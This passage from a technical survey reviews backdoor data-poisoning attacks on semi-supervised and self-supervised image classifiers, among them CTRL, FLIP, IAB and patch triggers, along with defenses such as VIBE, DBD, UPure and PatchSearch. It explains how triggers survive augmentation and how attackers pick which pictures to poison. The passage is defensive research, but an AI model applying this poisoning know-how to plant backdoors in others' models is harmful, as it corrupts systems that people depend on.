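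DBD has far more labels than the developer in these studies, but that alone is unlikely to stop the attack. When Shejwalkar and colleagues put the same pattern on 0.2 percent of CIFAR-10 and trained on all the labels, the ASR was 99.8 percent, or 88.9 percent with strong augmentation. None of the five defenses they tried against their attack works by withholding labels, so these results don't show how well DBD or ASD would work against it.

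### Removing the pattern from the pictures

If guessing labels can't break the link between trigger and class, a defender can try to damage the trigger before training. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called UPure, which converts each unlabeled picture into a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, adds random noise to the finest ones, and converts the result back into a picture. The noise disrupts a fine repetitive trigger but leaves the shapes of objects mostly intact.

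Against Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, UPure cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.1 to 0.2 percent with MixMatch, but accuracy fell from 92.7 to 87.6 percent. With FixMatch, the ASR was zero and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. With ReMixMatch, the ASR was still 29.6 percent. Lee and colleagues tested only repetitive triggers. A smooth overlay or a warp also changes the coarse parts of a picture, so UPure would probably remove less of such a trigger.

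Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, combine blurring with two changes to training, and report that the average ASR fell from 84.7 to 1.8 percent. Early in training, their method uses complementary labels, which tell the network which classes a picture does not belong to. The researchers expect a trigger to be harder to link to many exclusions than to a single class. Later, the method blends unlabeled pictures with labeled ones and gives the labeled picture the larger share, so that the trigger appears under many labels. Correctly guessing the label of a dog picture that contains the trigger serves the same purpose.

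The next table shows what each part does against the repetitive pattern with FixMatch as the learning method. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.2 / 93.8 | 71.1 / 91.8 |
| Blurring only | 92.6 / 8.9 | 59.4 / 11.2 |
| Complementary labels only | 86.4 / 1.2 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Blending only | 93.9 / 26.7 | 70.4 / 53.8 |
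| All of them | 93.4 / 2.5 | 65.4 / 3.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, the method loses no accuracy on clean data, but the full method lowered accuracy by almost six points on CIFAR-100. Blending alone preserved accuracy best but removed the least of the backdoor, especially with 100 classes. Wang, Geng and colleagues suggest that with so many classes the trigger still appears with the target label far more often than with any other.

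DBD could use either kind of purification, but purifying only the suspect pool would not be enough. Both studies assume that the labeled pictures are clean, whereas DBD's trusted pool can easily include a correctly labeled airplane picture that contains the trigger. The defender would have to purify every picture, so the trusted ones would lose detail too.

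## Estimating the true labels instead of discarding them

DBD and ASD either keep a label or drop it. Dropping a label loses information, because even a doubtful label makes some classes more likely than others. A defense can instead treat the given label as evidence about a hidden true label and weigh it against the picture's content. VIBE (Sabolić et al., 2025) does this for every picture, while two earlier methods estimated new labels only for suspicious ones.

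### A harmless backdoor against the harmful one

In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, 2023), the defender starts with a small set of suspect pictures, usually 5 percent of the training set, and guesses a label for each. If the guess agrees with the given label, the picture stays as it is. If not, the defender replaces the label with the guess and adds a stamp, a black two-by-two-pixel patch, to the corner of the picture. The network then trains on the whole dataset in the ordinary way.

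The network learns two rules. The attacker's trigger alone means "airplane", but the trigger with the defender's stamp means whatever label the defender guessed. After training, the defender stamps every picture before classifying it, so that the second rule applies. The stamp has little effect on pictures without a trigger, since the network has mostly seen the stamp and the trigger together.

Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 99.45 to 0.52 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 94.02 to 92.44 percent. But the attacker's backdoor is still in the network, so anyone who runs the network without the stamp is exposed to it.

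Despite the low ASR, the stamped network classified only 73 percent of triggered test pictures correctly, because it had learned from inaccurate guesses. Liu and colleagues therefore classify each picture with and without the stamp and reject it if the answers differ. In their tests, this method either rejected or correctly classified 99.4 percent of triggered pictures, but it also rejected 3.4 percent of clean ones.

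The defense's success also depends on how many samples are flagged as suspects. When Liu and colleagues flagged only 1 percent of the data, the ASR of IAB was 1.1 percent at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, but 53.7 percent at a rate of 10 percent and 82.2 percent at a rate of 20 percent. Flagging 5 percent kept the ASR below 1 percent at all three poisoning rates. The defender has to choose how much to flag without knowing the poisoning rate.

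*TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes a later defense called PDB (2024), which avoids guessing labels. The defender trains the network on stamped inputs whose labels have been reversibly changed, such as by adding one to every class number. At test time, the defender stamps each input and reverses the change in the network's output.

### One density model per class

In 2024, Sabolić and colleagues estimated new labels from SimCLR features. For each class, they fitted a normalizing flow, a model that learns a reversible transformation from the class's features z to values u with a standard bell-shaped distribution. The density of the features, which measures how typical they are of the class, is then

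p(z) = p(u) · |det(∂u/∂z)|.

A classifier must place every picture in some class because its probabilities have to add up to one, whereas a picture's density can be low for all ten classes at once.

This is useful because, in the earlier plots, BadNets left triggered CIFAR-10 pictures near their true class, while the label-consistent attack moved them far from all the clean ones. The size of the trigger can also matter. On a set of larger photographs, BadNets with a 32-by-32-pixel logo moved the pictures far away too.

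The defense first looks for the target class. If the triggered pictures have stayed near their true classes in feature space, the flow for the target class, say "airplane", has trained on mislabeled dogs, cats and other animals, so it gives unusually high densities to pictures from other classes. If the triggered pictures have moved away from their true classes, at least 5 percent of the pictures in the target class have almost no density under any other class's flow.

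Within the target class, the defense compares the density under the given label y with the highest density under any other label:

s(z) = p_y(z) / max_{k≠y} p_k(z).

A triggered picture of a dog has a low ratio if its features still lie among those of other dogs. The ratio is very high if the features have moved far away, because only the flow for "airplane" was trained on similar features.

In the first case, the method relabels the most suspicious 15 percent of the target class, keeps the labels of the least suspicious 30 percent, and removes the rest from the training set. Each new label is the class, other than the given one, with the highest density. The classifier trains first on the pictures that kept their labels and all the other classes, then for two more epochs on the relabeled pictures.

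The next table gives the ASR in percent for different combinations of these steps.

| Training | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures with their given labels | 100 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| The same, then two epochs on relabeled pictures | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Filtered pictures only | 95.9 | 51.0 | 5.3 |
| Filtered pictures, then two epochs on relabeled ones | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Filtering alone barely weakened BadNets, but training for two epochs on relabeled pictures removed most of the backdoor, even after the network had trained on all the poisoned data. Wang and colleagues' neighbour vote had also worked far better with corrected labels than with deletion alone.

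The new labels were correct for 88 to 93 percent of the pictures under four standard attacks, but for only 36.5 percent under Adaptive-Blend and 42.1 percent under a similar attack with patches. The final ASR was still about 0.2 percent for both. In the patch attack, filtering alone had already lowered the ASR to that level, so relabeling could hardly reduce it further. The wrong labels could also do little harm, because a new label is never the one the attacker gave. This rule also means that any genuine airplane among the suspects gets a wrong label.

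The defense works only if it finds the target class. When BadNets poisoned only 0.1 percent of CIFAR-10, the defense missed the target class and the attack success rate stayed at 99 percent. The method also assumes that the attack has a single target.

### A hidden label for every picture

VIBE doesn't look for a target class or divide the data into pools. Sabolić and colleagues assume that each picture x has a given label y, which the defender can see, and a true label l, which the defender can't. Their model has two parts. The classifier p(l | x) estimates the true class from the picture, and the labeling model p(y | l, x) gives the probability that a picture of class l ended up with label y. The probability of the given label is a sum over the K possible true classes, and training tries to maximise the log-likelihood

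ℓ = Σ_i ln Σ_l p(y_i | l, x_i) p(l | x_i).

If training goes well, the labeling model accounts for the false labels, so the classifier doesn't have to. After training, the defender uses only the classifier.

Bayes' rule combines the two parts into an estimate of the true label, q(l), which is proportional to p(y | l, x) p(l | x). Suppose the attacker's target is "cat" and a picture with that label looks 95 percent dog and 3 percent cat to the classifier. Suppose also that true dogs have the label "cat" 5 percent of the time, and true cats 95 percent of the time. The two products are

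dog: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

cat: 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285

so the picture is a dog with a probability of about 62 percent. The label has reduced the classifier's confidence from 95 percent but hasn't overturned its answer.

With these rates, "dog" wins only if the classifier gives it more than 0.95/0.05, or 19, times the probability of "cat". If only 1 percent of dogs had the false label, and 99 percent of cats the correct one, the ratio would have to exceed 99. A low poisoning rate therefore makes each false label harder to correct, although there are fewer of them. Sabolić and colleagues emphasise the smaller number of false labels and report that VIBE remained robust to BadNets at poisoning rates from 0.1 to 20 percent.

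VIBE trains with the expectation-maximization algorithm, which works on a lower bound of the log-likelihood:

ℓ ≥ Σ_i Σ_l q_i(l) ln [ p(y_i | l, x_i) p(l | x_i) / q_i(l) ].

The E-step holds the network fixed and improves the estimates q. The M-step holds the estimates fixed and improves the network.

### The E-step and its class totals

If the E-step had no other constraint, Bayes' rule would give the best estimates. VIBE also requires the estimates to add up to a set share π_l of the dataset for each class. Let N be the number of pictures, P_il the product p(y_i | l, x_i) p(l | x_i), and Q_il = q_i(l)/N. The E-step then maximises

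Σ Q_il ln P_il + (1/λ) H(Q),

where each row of Q sums to 1/N and each column to π_l. H is the entropy, which is higher when the estimates are less certain.

This is an entropy-regularized optimal transport problem. It resembles sending N equal parcels to K warehouses of fixed capacity at the lowest total cost, where −ln P_il is the cost of sending parcel i to warehouse l. The entropy term allows a parcel to be split between warehouses.

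Sabolić and colleagues show that the solution has the form

Q_il = u_i · P_il^λ · v_l,

with one positive factor for each picture and one for each class. A procedure called matrix scaling finds the factors. It rescales every row to the right sum, then every column, which disturbs the rows a little, and repeats until both are right.

The 62 percent in the example holds for an exponent of λ = 1, but VIBE uses λ = 25. Raising both products to the 25th power changes the odds in favor of "dog" from 1.7 to 1 to about 350,000 to 1, so VIBE would treat the picture as almost certainly a dog. Values of 10 and 50 worked about equally well against BadNets. But even λ = 10 gives odds of about 165 to 1, so these tests don't show how well less certain estimates would work.

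The class totals can also change an answer. For example, a dataset might contain two pictures that each look 95 percent likely to be a dog and 3 percent likely to be a cat, with the first labeled "cat" and the second "dog". If the totals require one dog and one cat, the probability that the first picture is a dog falls from 62 to 5 percent, even at λ = 1, because one picture must be the cat and only the labels distinguish the two.

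Correct class totals help a lot against a dirty-label attack. In the earlier example with 5 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 7,250 pictures were labeled "airplane", but only 5,000 were airplanes. With equal totals, 2,250 pictures have to move to other classes, each of which has exactly 250 free places. The assignment favors moving the pictures that look least like airplanes.

### The M-step and the prototypes

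VIBE scales the encoder's features to length 1, so that every picture becomes a point v on a sphere. Each true class has a prototype μ_l on the same sphere, and the classifier compares the picture with all the prototypes:

p(l | x) = π_l exp(κ μ_l · v) / Σ_k π_k exp(κ μ_k · v).

The number κ sets how sharply the probabilities respond to similarity and is 10 for CIFAR-10. If the class totals are equal and a picture's cosine similarity to the dog prototype is 0.29 higher than to the cat prototype, the classifier gives "dog" 19 times the probability of "cat".

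The labeling model has a second set of prototypes, one for each given label, and compares them with the sum μ_l + v. Because this sum includes the picture's features, the model can learn that only pictures of dogs with a trigger have false labels. A simpler version uses μ_l alone, so it assigns all pictures of dogs the same chance of a false label. On CIFAR-10, the full version had an average ASR of 3.2 percent and the simpler one 6.8 percent.

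The M-step uses gradient descent to minimise

−Σ_i Σ_l q_i(l) [ ln p(l | x_i) + ln p(y_i | l, x_i) ].

The first term trains the classifier on the estimated labels, and the second trains the labeling model to capture how true classes and given labels are related. VIBE takes 30,000 gradient steps in total and repeats the E-step after every 1,000 steps.

### Why the starting point matters

The likelihood alone doesn't rule out a backdoor. Suppose the classifier assigns every dog image that contains the trigger to "airplane". Then the given labels all agree with the classifier, the labeling model has nothing to correct, and the log-likelihood can get close to zero, its highest possible value.

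The correct solution can score worse. In the simpler version, with 4,750 dogs labeled "dog" and 250 labeled "airplane", the dogs contribute at best

4,750 ln 0.95 + 250 ln 0.05 ≈ −993.

In the simpler version, the backdoor would therefore have the higher likelihood. The full version could match that likelihood by learning that the trigger changes the label, but could not exceed it. Sabolić and colleagues acknowledge that maximising the likelihood directly doesn't guarantee the right classifier.

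The class totals help counter the backdoor because the extra airplane labels don't fit within them. But they can't be the whole explanation. In an all-to-all attack, each class loses as many labels as it gains, so the totals don't change. VIBE still reduced the ASR of an all-to-all BadNets attack from 91.5 percent to 0.6 percent with the simpler version and 1.2 percent with the full one.

The other safeguard is the starting encoder, which Sabolić and colleagues pretrain on the poisoned pictures with a self-supervised method called All4One. If its features place a dog picture with the trigger among other dogs, the first E-step can correct the label, and the M-step then trains on the corrected label. With a random encoder, the features would provide little evidence against the given labels, so the first estimates would probably follow them and the M-step would amount to ordinary training on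 poisoned data.

In their comparison, pretraining made VIBE converge faster and reach a higher lower bound. It also brought clean accuracy close to that of supervised training on correct labels.

### How accurate the estimates are

VIBE's estimated labels matched the true ones for 99 percent of pictures in CIFAR-10 and 95 percent in CIFAR-100. At the paper's usual poisoning rate of 10 percent, about a tenth of the given labels are false, so VIBE would have cut the number of false labels by around nine-tenths in CIFAR-10 and half in CIFAR-100.

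The CIFAR-100 result also shows why it helps to keep the given labels as evidence. The classifier was only about 74 percent accurate on new pictures. It was probably more accurate on its training pictures, but the given labels must account for much of the difference.

The simpler labeling model amounts to a table of how often each true class receives each label, so someone inspecting the dataset could also use it to find the attacker's rule and the classes it targets. In the all-to-all attack, a tenth of each class had the next class's label. The table matched the true proportions to one decimal place for eight of the ten labels and was off by 0.1 or 0.2 for the other two.

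Sabolić and colleagues also designed an attack against VIBE's starting encoder. They tuned a trigger covering the whole picture so that the features of triggered pictures would be near the center of the target class, and poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10 with it. The ASR was 99.2 percent after ordinary training but 0.6 percent with VIBE, or 0.8 percent in the paper's appendix. VIBE had reassigned the triggered pictures to their true classes.

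This is a good result against a strong trigger, but it covers only one way an attacker could adapt. The attacker didn't try to choose pictures whose false labels would be hard to correct.

An attack called FLIP chooses which pictures to mislabel and changes only their labels. It picks the false labels so that training on them imitates training on data with a conventional backdoor. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reports that changing 3 percent of CIFAR-10's labels made a network assign 99.7 percent of triggered pictures from one class to the attacker's target class.

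Dey and Islam tested a defense that uses an encoder trained without labels to compare each picture with the average features of every class, then deletes the pictures that fit another class better. It left about a quarter of the attack's effect in three of four class pairs. Of the defenses they tried, this kind was also the first to fail against an attacker who knew the defense and chose the false labels accordingly. They did not test VIBE, which has the advantage of a labeling model but also relies on comparisons with class prototypes. These comparisons provide little information about a picture that lies between two classes.

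### Equal classes and a clean encoder

VIBE learns its class totals, but they can hardly change during training. The share π_l is proportional to exp(0.02 θ_l), where θ_l is a trainable number. For one class to be twice as large as another, their numbers must differ by about 35. At the learning rate that Sabolić and colleagues use for the network, 30,000 steps of plain gradient descent can move each number by at most 0.6. Momentum, which speeds up such movement, might increase this tenfold, which is still far too little. Unless the defender sets unequal totals at the start, VIBE in effect assumes classes of nearly equal size.

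This could cause many errors on an unbalanced dataset. With 9,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, equal totals would force VIBE to label 4,000 dogs as cats, even if nobody had poisoned the data. All the datasets in the VIBE paper have equal or nearly equal classes, so its results don't show how well the method works on unequal ones. GTSRB would be a natural test because some traffic signs are much more common than others. A defender can't find the right totals by counting the given labels, since a dirty-label attack inflates the target class.

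VIBE also needs an encoder that hasn't learned the trigger. If triggered pictures form their own group in the starting features, one prototype can move toward that group, and the classifier can learn the false label as easily as a real class. Liu and colleagues report that the IAB attack produces such groups after self-supervised training, and blame them for DBD's failure against it. The VIBE paper doesn't test VIBE against IAB.

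Sabolić and colleagues tested VIBE against CTRL, an attack designed to plant a trigger during self-supervised training. With a SimCLR encoder, the attack success rate (ASR) was 26.8 percent. Adding a method that makes the encoder more resistant lowered the ASR to 4.2 percent, but clean accuracy fell from 84.5 to 71.6 percent.

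## Whether label-free pretraining learns the trigger

DBD and VIBE both rely on the assumption that an encoder trained without labels places a dog picture containing the trigger among other dog pictures. CTRL targets that assumption directly by altering only the pictures and leaving every label correct. Whether such an attack works depends mainly on which pictures contain the trigger and whether the trigger survives the random changes made to pictures during pretraining.

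### Why a trigger helps the encoder

With a batch of 512 pictures, SimCLR trains the encoder to pick out a view's partner among 1,023 candidates. If 5 percent of the pictures contain a trigger that survives in every view, the batch includes about 26 triggered pictures. An encoder that detects the trigger can then narrow the search for a triggered view's partner to about 52 candidates. Even if it could do nothing else, its loss on that view would fall from about 6.9 to 4.0. This reduction requires no labels and doesn't depend on which classes the triggered pictures come from.

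To create a backdoor, the encoder must also tie the trigger to a class. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), who introduced CTRL in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, explain this tie with a simplified model. Let f(x) be the features of a clean picture and f(r) those of the trigger, and suppose that the triggered picture has the features (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r). If x⁺ and r⁺ are the picture and the trigger as they appear in the second view, training increases the similarity

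(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [ f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺) ].

The f(x)·f(x⁺) term rewards the encoder for recognising the picture's content in both views, and the f(r)·f(r⁺) term rewards it for recognising the trigger. The mixed terms in square brackets reward it for giving the trigger and the content similar features.

If all the poisoned pictures are airplanes, every mixed term pulls the trigger's features toward those of airplanes. These pulls largely cancel if the attacker spreads the trigger evenly over ten classes and the encoder also spaces those classes evenly. In both cases, the training objective still rewards recognising the trigger.

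Poisoning a single class can therefore create a backdoor through pretraining alone. A classifier later trained on these features with correct labels will still classify dog images containing the trigger as airplanes. Poisoning many classes may leave a trace of the trigger in the features, but this trace leads to a chosen target label only if the classifier head is then trained on false labels.

### Patches on a single class

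Saha, Tejankar and colleagues tested single-class poisoning in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* in 2021. They used an ImageNet subset with 100 classes and pasted a 50-by-50-pixel patch at random positions on about 650 pictures, which were half of one class and 0.5 percent of the whole set. After pretraining an encoder on the unlabeled pictures, they trained a linear classifier on clean, correctly labeled pictures that made up 1 percent of the data.

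They compared six pretraining methods. MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF compare altered views of a picture, as SimCLR does. Jigsaw trains the network to work out the arrangement of shuffled pieces, and RotNet trains it to tell how far a picture has been turned. A masked autoencoder (MAE) fills in hidden parts of a picture. The table gives averages over ten pairs of target class and patch, with the paper's false positive counts converted to attack success rates.

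| Pretraining method | Clean accuracy after poisoning | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.1% | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 61.6% | 0.3% | 29.1% |
| MSF | 60.1% | 0.3% | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | 20.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| MAE | 64.6% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The ASR varied widely around these averages, depending on the target class. With BYOL, it was 5.8 percent when the target was a vacuum cleaner and 74.4 percent when it was a gas mask. The ASR also rose with the amount of poison. With MoCo v2, the average rose to 34 percent when the attacker patched every image in the target class, or 1 percent of the data, and the attack had almost no effect at 0.05 percent.

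Jigsaw and RotNet resisted the patch, but their accuracy is too low for them to be useful replacements. MAE looks more promising, though the comparison isn't quite fair because Saha and colleagues gave it a larger network of a different type, a vision transformer, and fine-tuned all of it instead of training only a linear classifier.

In a later study, *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) pretrained vision transformers with MAE and with MoCo v3, a newer version of MoCo, and fully fine-tuned them. The ASR was 2.0 percent for MAE, averaged over four target classes, and 13.9 percent for MoCo v3, averaged over ten. When they trained only a linear classifier on top of MoCo v3 instead, the ASR was 34.5 percent. Fine-tuning therefore explains part of MAE's resistance, but probably not all of it.

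These tests don't show that MAE would protect DBD against a dirty-label attack. An autoencoder that fills in a half-hidden patch has to represent the patch, and a head trained on false labels might be able to use that representation.

### Why both views must contain the trigger

When Saha and colleagues made sure that the patch appeared in only one of the two views, the attack's average ASR on MoCo v2 fell from 9.3 to 1.1 percent. This counts against the idea that the attack works because cropping sometimes leaves the patch in one view and removes it from the other, so that training pulls a view with the patch toward a view that shows only, say, a Rottweiler. When they also put the patch on random pictures from all classes, this time in both views, the average ASR was 0.9 percent.

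If α stays fixed, Li and colleagues' simplified model doesn't predict such a large drop, because one of the mixed terms remains when only one view contains the trigger. But the encoder can change α. The easiest way for it to match the views is to ignore a trigger that appears in only one of them, whereas a trigger that appears in both helps it match them.

Li and colleagues' results support Huang and colleagues' argument that augmentation protects the encoder, but only for triggers that augmentation often removes. Li and colleagues added a five-by-five-pixel patch to 1 percent of CIFAR-10 images, all from one class. With SimCLR, the attack success rate was 33.2 percent when the patch was placed at random positions and 10.5 percent when it was fixed in the lower right corner, where cropping removes or distorts it more often. The lower rate is about chance for ten classes under their scoring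 method.

### Patterns that survive augmentation

CTRL avoids this weakness with a trigger that covers the whole picture, so any crop large enough to show the object also contains part of the trigger. It strengthens a few wave patterns in the colours, which adds a faint, regular ripple. People notice small changes in colour less than changes in brightness, so the ripple is harder to see.

Li and colleagues added this trigger to 1 percent of each dataset, using only examples from the target class, and trained the final classifier on correct labels. SimSiam, in the last column, is another method that compares two views.

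| Dataset | ASR with SimCLR | ASR with BYOL | ASR with SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet subset, 100 classes | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of at least 99 percent on CIFAR-10, but that requires a much stronger trigger at test time than in training. An attacker can strengthen the trigger at test time because nobody inspects test pictures as part of the training set. The results in the table already use a trigger twice as strong at test time as in training. In separate tests with SimCLR, the success rate was 36 percent at the training strength and reached 99 percent at five times that strength.

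When the attacker uses the same trigger strength in training and at test time, strengthening the trigger helps only up to a point. Li and colleagues counted how many of the 100 nearest neighbours of each triggered test picture belonged to the target class. As they strengthened the trigger, this share rose from zero to 100 percent and then fell back to zero. The attack success rate followed the same course, but at somewhat higher trigger strengths. A very strong trigger dominates the features, so the triggered pictures form a separate group away from the target class.

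An attacker who relies on pretraining alone has to avoid forming such a separate group. In a dirty-label attack, however, the group helps the attacker, because a head that trains on the false labels can easily learn to recognise it. A trigger that is too strong for CTRL can therefore still be dangerous to DBD.

Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022) describe a related trigger in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*. They choose wave patterns that survive common image filters and look different from one picture to the next. After pretraining on poisoned CIFAR-10 with SimCLR or MoCo v2, they trained classifiers for CIFAR-10, GTSRB and another set of photographs, and report an ASR above 90 percent on all three. The backdoor carried over to traffic signs, which CIFAR-10 doesn't contain.

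Triggers that resemble the augmentations are much less effective. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove a limiting case in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*. If an encoder gives identical features to all augmented versions of a picture, a trigger that is itself one of the augmentations can't change the features, so it can't create a backdoor.

Real encoders only approximate this, but they also seem to ignore some small changes that aren't among the augmentations. A classifier that Zhang et al. trained on SimCLR features had difficulty distinguishing WaNet's warped pictures from ordinarily augmented ones. That fits the very low ASR that Huang et al. and Gao et al. each measured for DBD against WaNet on CIFAR-10.

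The proof also suggests how to design a better trigger. Zhang and colleagues optimised an almost invisible one to differ as much as possible in colour from the augmented pictures, and its average ASR was 99.09 percent. But their attacker tampers with the encoder directly, so this figure doesn't show what poisoned pictures could achieve against a defender who runs the pretraining. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tampered face encoders, mistakenly lists the attack as data poisoning. For actual data poisoning, Zhang and colleagues cite lower rates, such as 84.6 percent for the BLTO method with SimSiam on CIFAR-10.

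### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Keeping the pretraining method secret would give a defender little protection. Like CTRL, *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows neither the network nor the pretraining method. The attacker has a small collection of pictures of the target class and poisons at most about 0.5 percent of the data.

*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) counts six attacks that poison contrastive learning through pictures alone. It treats attacks on picture-caption pairs as easier, because altering a caption is much like altering a label. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* lists newer variants, including triggers that vary by picture, triggers tailored to the augmentations, and attacks on encoders used for object detection.

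### When the trigger appears in many classes

The attacks with high success rates in these studies put the trigger on pictures of one class, whereas a typical dirty-label attack puts it on pictures of many classes. An experiment in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this difference matters. The attacker in the experiment has a dataset without labels, so they can't look up which pictures belong to the same class.

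Researchers stamped a BadNets patch on 6 percent of the CIFAR-10 pictures used for pretraining and varied only how they chose those pictures: at random, from one cluster of pictures with similar features, or by taking a single picture and its nearest neighbours. They trained the final classifier on correct labels. Barlow Twins is another pretraining method that compares views of the same picture.

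| Choice of pictures | Share from the most common class | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 14.9% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| One cluster | 86.9% | 98.8% | 44.0% | 47.9% | 19.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.4% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 41.4% | 44.3% |

The four columns on the right give the ASR. Within each column, the patch, the amount of poison and the pretraining method are the same, so the large differences must come from the choice of pictures. When Wang and colleagues used the true labels to take all the poisoned pictures from one class, the ASR with SimCLR was 95.3 or 99.6 percent, depending on the class. With SimCLR on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR was 1.2 percent for random selection and 74.5 percent for nearest neighbours.

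These results explain why DBD's feature plots don't contradict the attacks on pretraining. Huang and colleagues plotted BadNets pictures from many classes and found them near their true classes. Saha and colleagues poisoned a single class and plotted triggered test pictures from various classes. These pictures lay close to the target class with the poisoned encoder but were scattered with a clean one.

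Huang and colleagues didn't test attacks on self-supervised learning because they believed such attacks need control over the training loss or another part of the training. But the attack by Saha and colleagues changes only pictures, so it falls within DBD's threat model. A clean-label poisoned dataset with its labels removed is also a case of single-class poisoning.

A trigger can affect the encoder even when it appears in many classes. Saha and colleagues put patches on a random 5 percent of their training pictures and measured accuracy on patched test pictures. Averaged over five patches, accuracy was 46.6 percent with a clean encoder and 41.7 percent with a poisoned one. One patch accounted for most of the drop, lowering accuracy from 46.5 to 30.6 percent, while another had no effect.

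An encoder may learn a trigger more strongly when it covers the whole picture. Wang and colleagues repeated the random selection on CIFAR-10 with a Blend trigger, and the ASR with SimCLR was 26.6 percent. Accuracy was 86.5 percent on clean pictures but only 47.7 percent on triggered ones. They didn't report results for a clean encoder on the same triggered pictures, and the overlay might lower accuracy just by obscuring them.

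Such tests can also understate the danger to DBD, because their classifiers train on correct labels, while DBD's head trains on false ones. IAB's triggered pictures form groups after pretraining, so IAB probably leaves a trace that DBD's head can use.

### DBD and VIBE against CTRL

Sabolić and colleagues tested VIBE, DBD and an undefended linear classifier against CTRL on CIFAR-10. They added a method, MIMIC, to make the encoder more resistant. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

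| Method | SimCLR | SimCLR with MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no defense | 81.0 / 64.3 | 61.9 / 7.7 |
| DBD | 51.4 / 30.6 | 49.8 / 0.0 |
| VIBE | 84.5 / 26.8 | 71.6 / 4.2 |

Both defenses cut the ASR by more than half, but without MIMIC neither came close to removing the backdoor. This is the expected result if the encoder already links the trigger to the class. CTRL's labels are correct, so DBD has no false labels to find and VIBE has none to correct. Both methods do train the encoder further, which may weaken the link. In a test by Li and colleagues, the ASR was 71.7 percent after fine-tuning the whole network on correct labels and 86.3 percent after training only the classifier.

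DBD's accuracy was only 51.4 percent, so we can't tell much from its ASR about how well it would work in practice. After trying different settings, Sabolić and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the labels that DBD discards. Yet DBD discards half the labels in every test, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually stays above 90 percent. They note that attacks on self-supervised learning usually assume a small labeled set. If they also used one here, losing half of it would reduce accuracy far more. VIBE's result is easier to interpret because its accuracy was higher than the undefended classifier's.

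CTRL was also fragile. The attack worked when Sabolić and colleagues stored the poisoned pictures as decimal numbers, but failed when they used the usual format, which rounds every brightness value to a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker who posted ordinary image files would therefore have failed in their setup.

They couldn't reproduce the 2021 patch attack at all. Tejankar and colleagues did reproduce it on ImageNet pictures, with an attack success rate of 42.0 percent for BYOL, though two of them had worked on the original attack. Wang and colleagues' results with a BadNets patch are more independent evidence that patches on a single class can work. The threat is real, but its size seems to depend a good deal on details of the setup.

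### Distilling a clean encoder

One remedy is distillation, which trains a new encoder (the student) to copy the poisoned one (the teacher) using only clean pictures. Saha and colleagues used a version in which the teacher measures how similar each picture is to a set of reference pictures, and the student learns to reproduce these similarities. The clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so the student isn't trained to copy the teacher's response to it.

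They tried this on MoCo v2 encoders with 1 percent of the data poisoned.

| Clean pictures used, as a share of the dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 50.1% | 34.0% |
| 25% | 44.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 38.3% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 32.1% | 1.1% |

Distillation removed nearly all of the backdoor, but with 5 percent of the data the model lost more than a third of its accuracy. The clean pictures need no labels, but someone has to know that they are free of triggers, and 25 percent of this dataset is about 32,000 pictures. DBD and VIBE assume the defender has no clean data, and such a defender couldn't use this method.

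### Finding the patches with PatchSearch

Tejankar and colleagues' method, PatchSearch, needs neither clean data nor labels. It relies on the fact that a successful trigger moves other pictures toward the target class in feature space.

1. The defender pretrains an encoder on the poisoned pictures and sorts the features into 1,000 clusters.
2. For a given picture, PatchSearch finds the small region that contributes most to its place in its cluster.
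3. It pastes this region onto 1,000 other pictures and counts how many of them move to the same cluster. This count is the picture's poison score.
4. It scores two pictures from each cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats this until no clusters remain.
5. The 20 regions with the highest scores serve as examples for training a small classifier, which searches the whole dataset for similar patches.
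6. The defender deletes the pictures that the classifier flags and pretrains a new encoder on the rest.

The search scores only about 6 percent of the pictures. In a test with BYOL, where roughly 650 pictures (0.5 percent) were poisoned, the classifier found 98 percent of them. About 41 percent of the pictures it flagged were clean, but losing them hardly mattered because it flagged only about 1,100 of the 127,000 pictures.

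Tejankar and colleagues also tested i-CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a piece of one picture onto another during pretraining. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over ten target classes.

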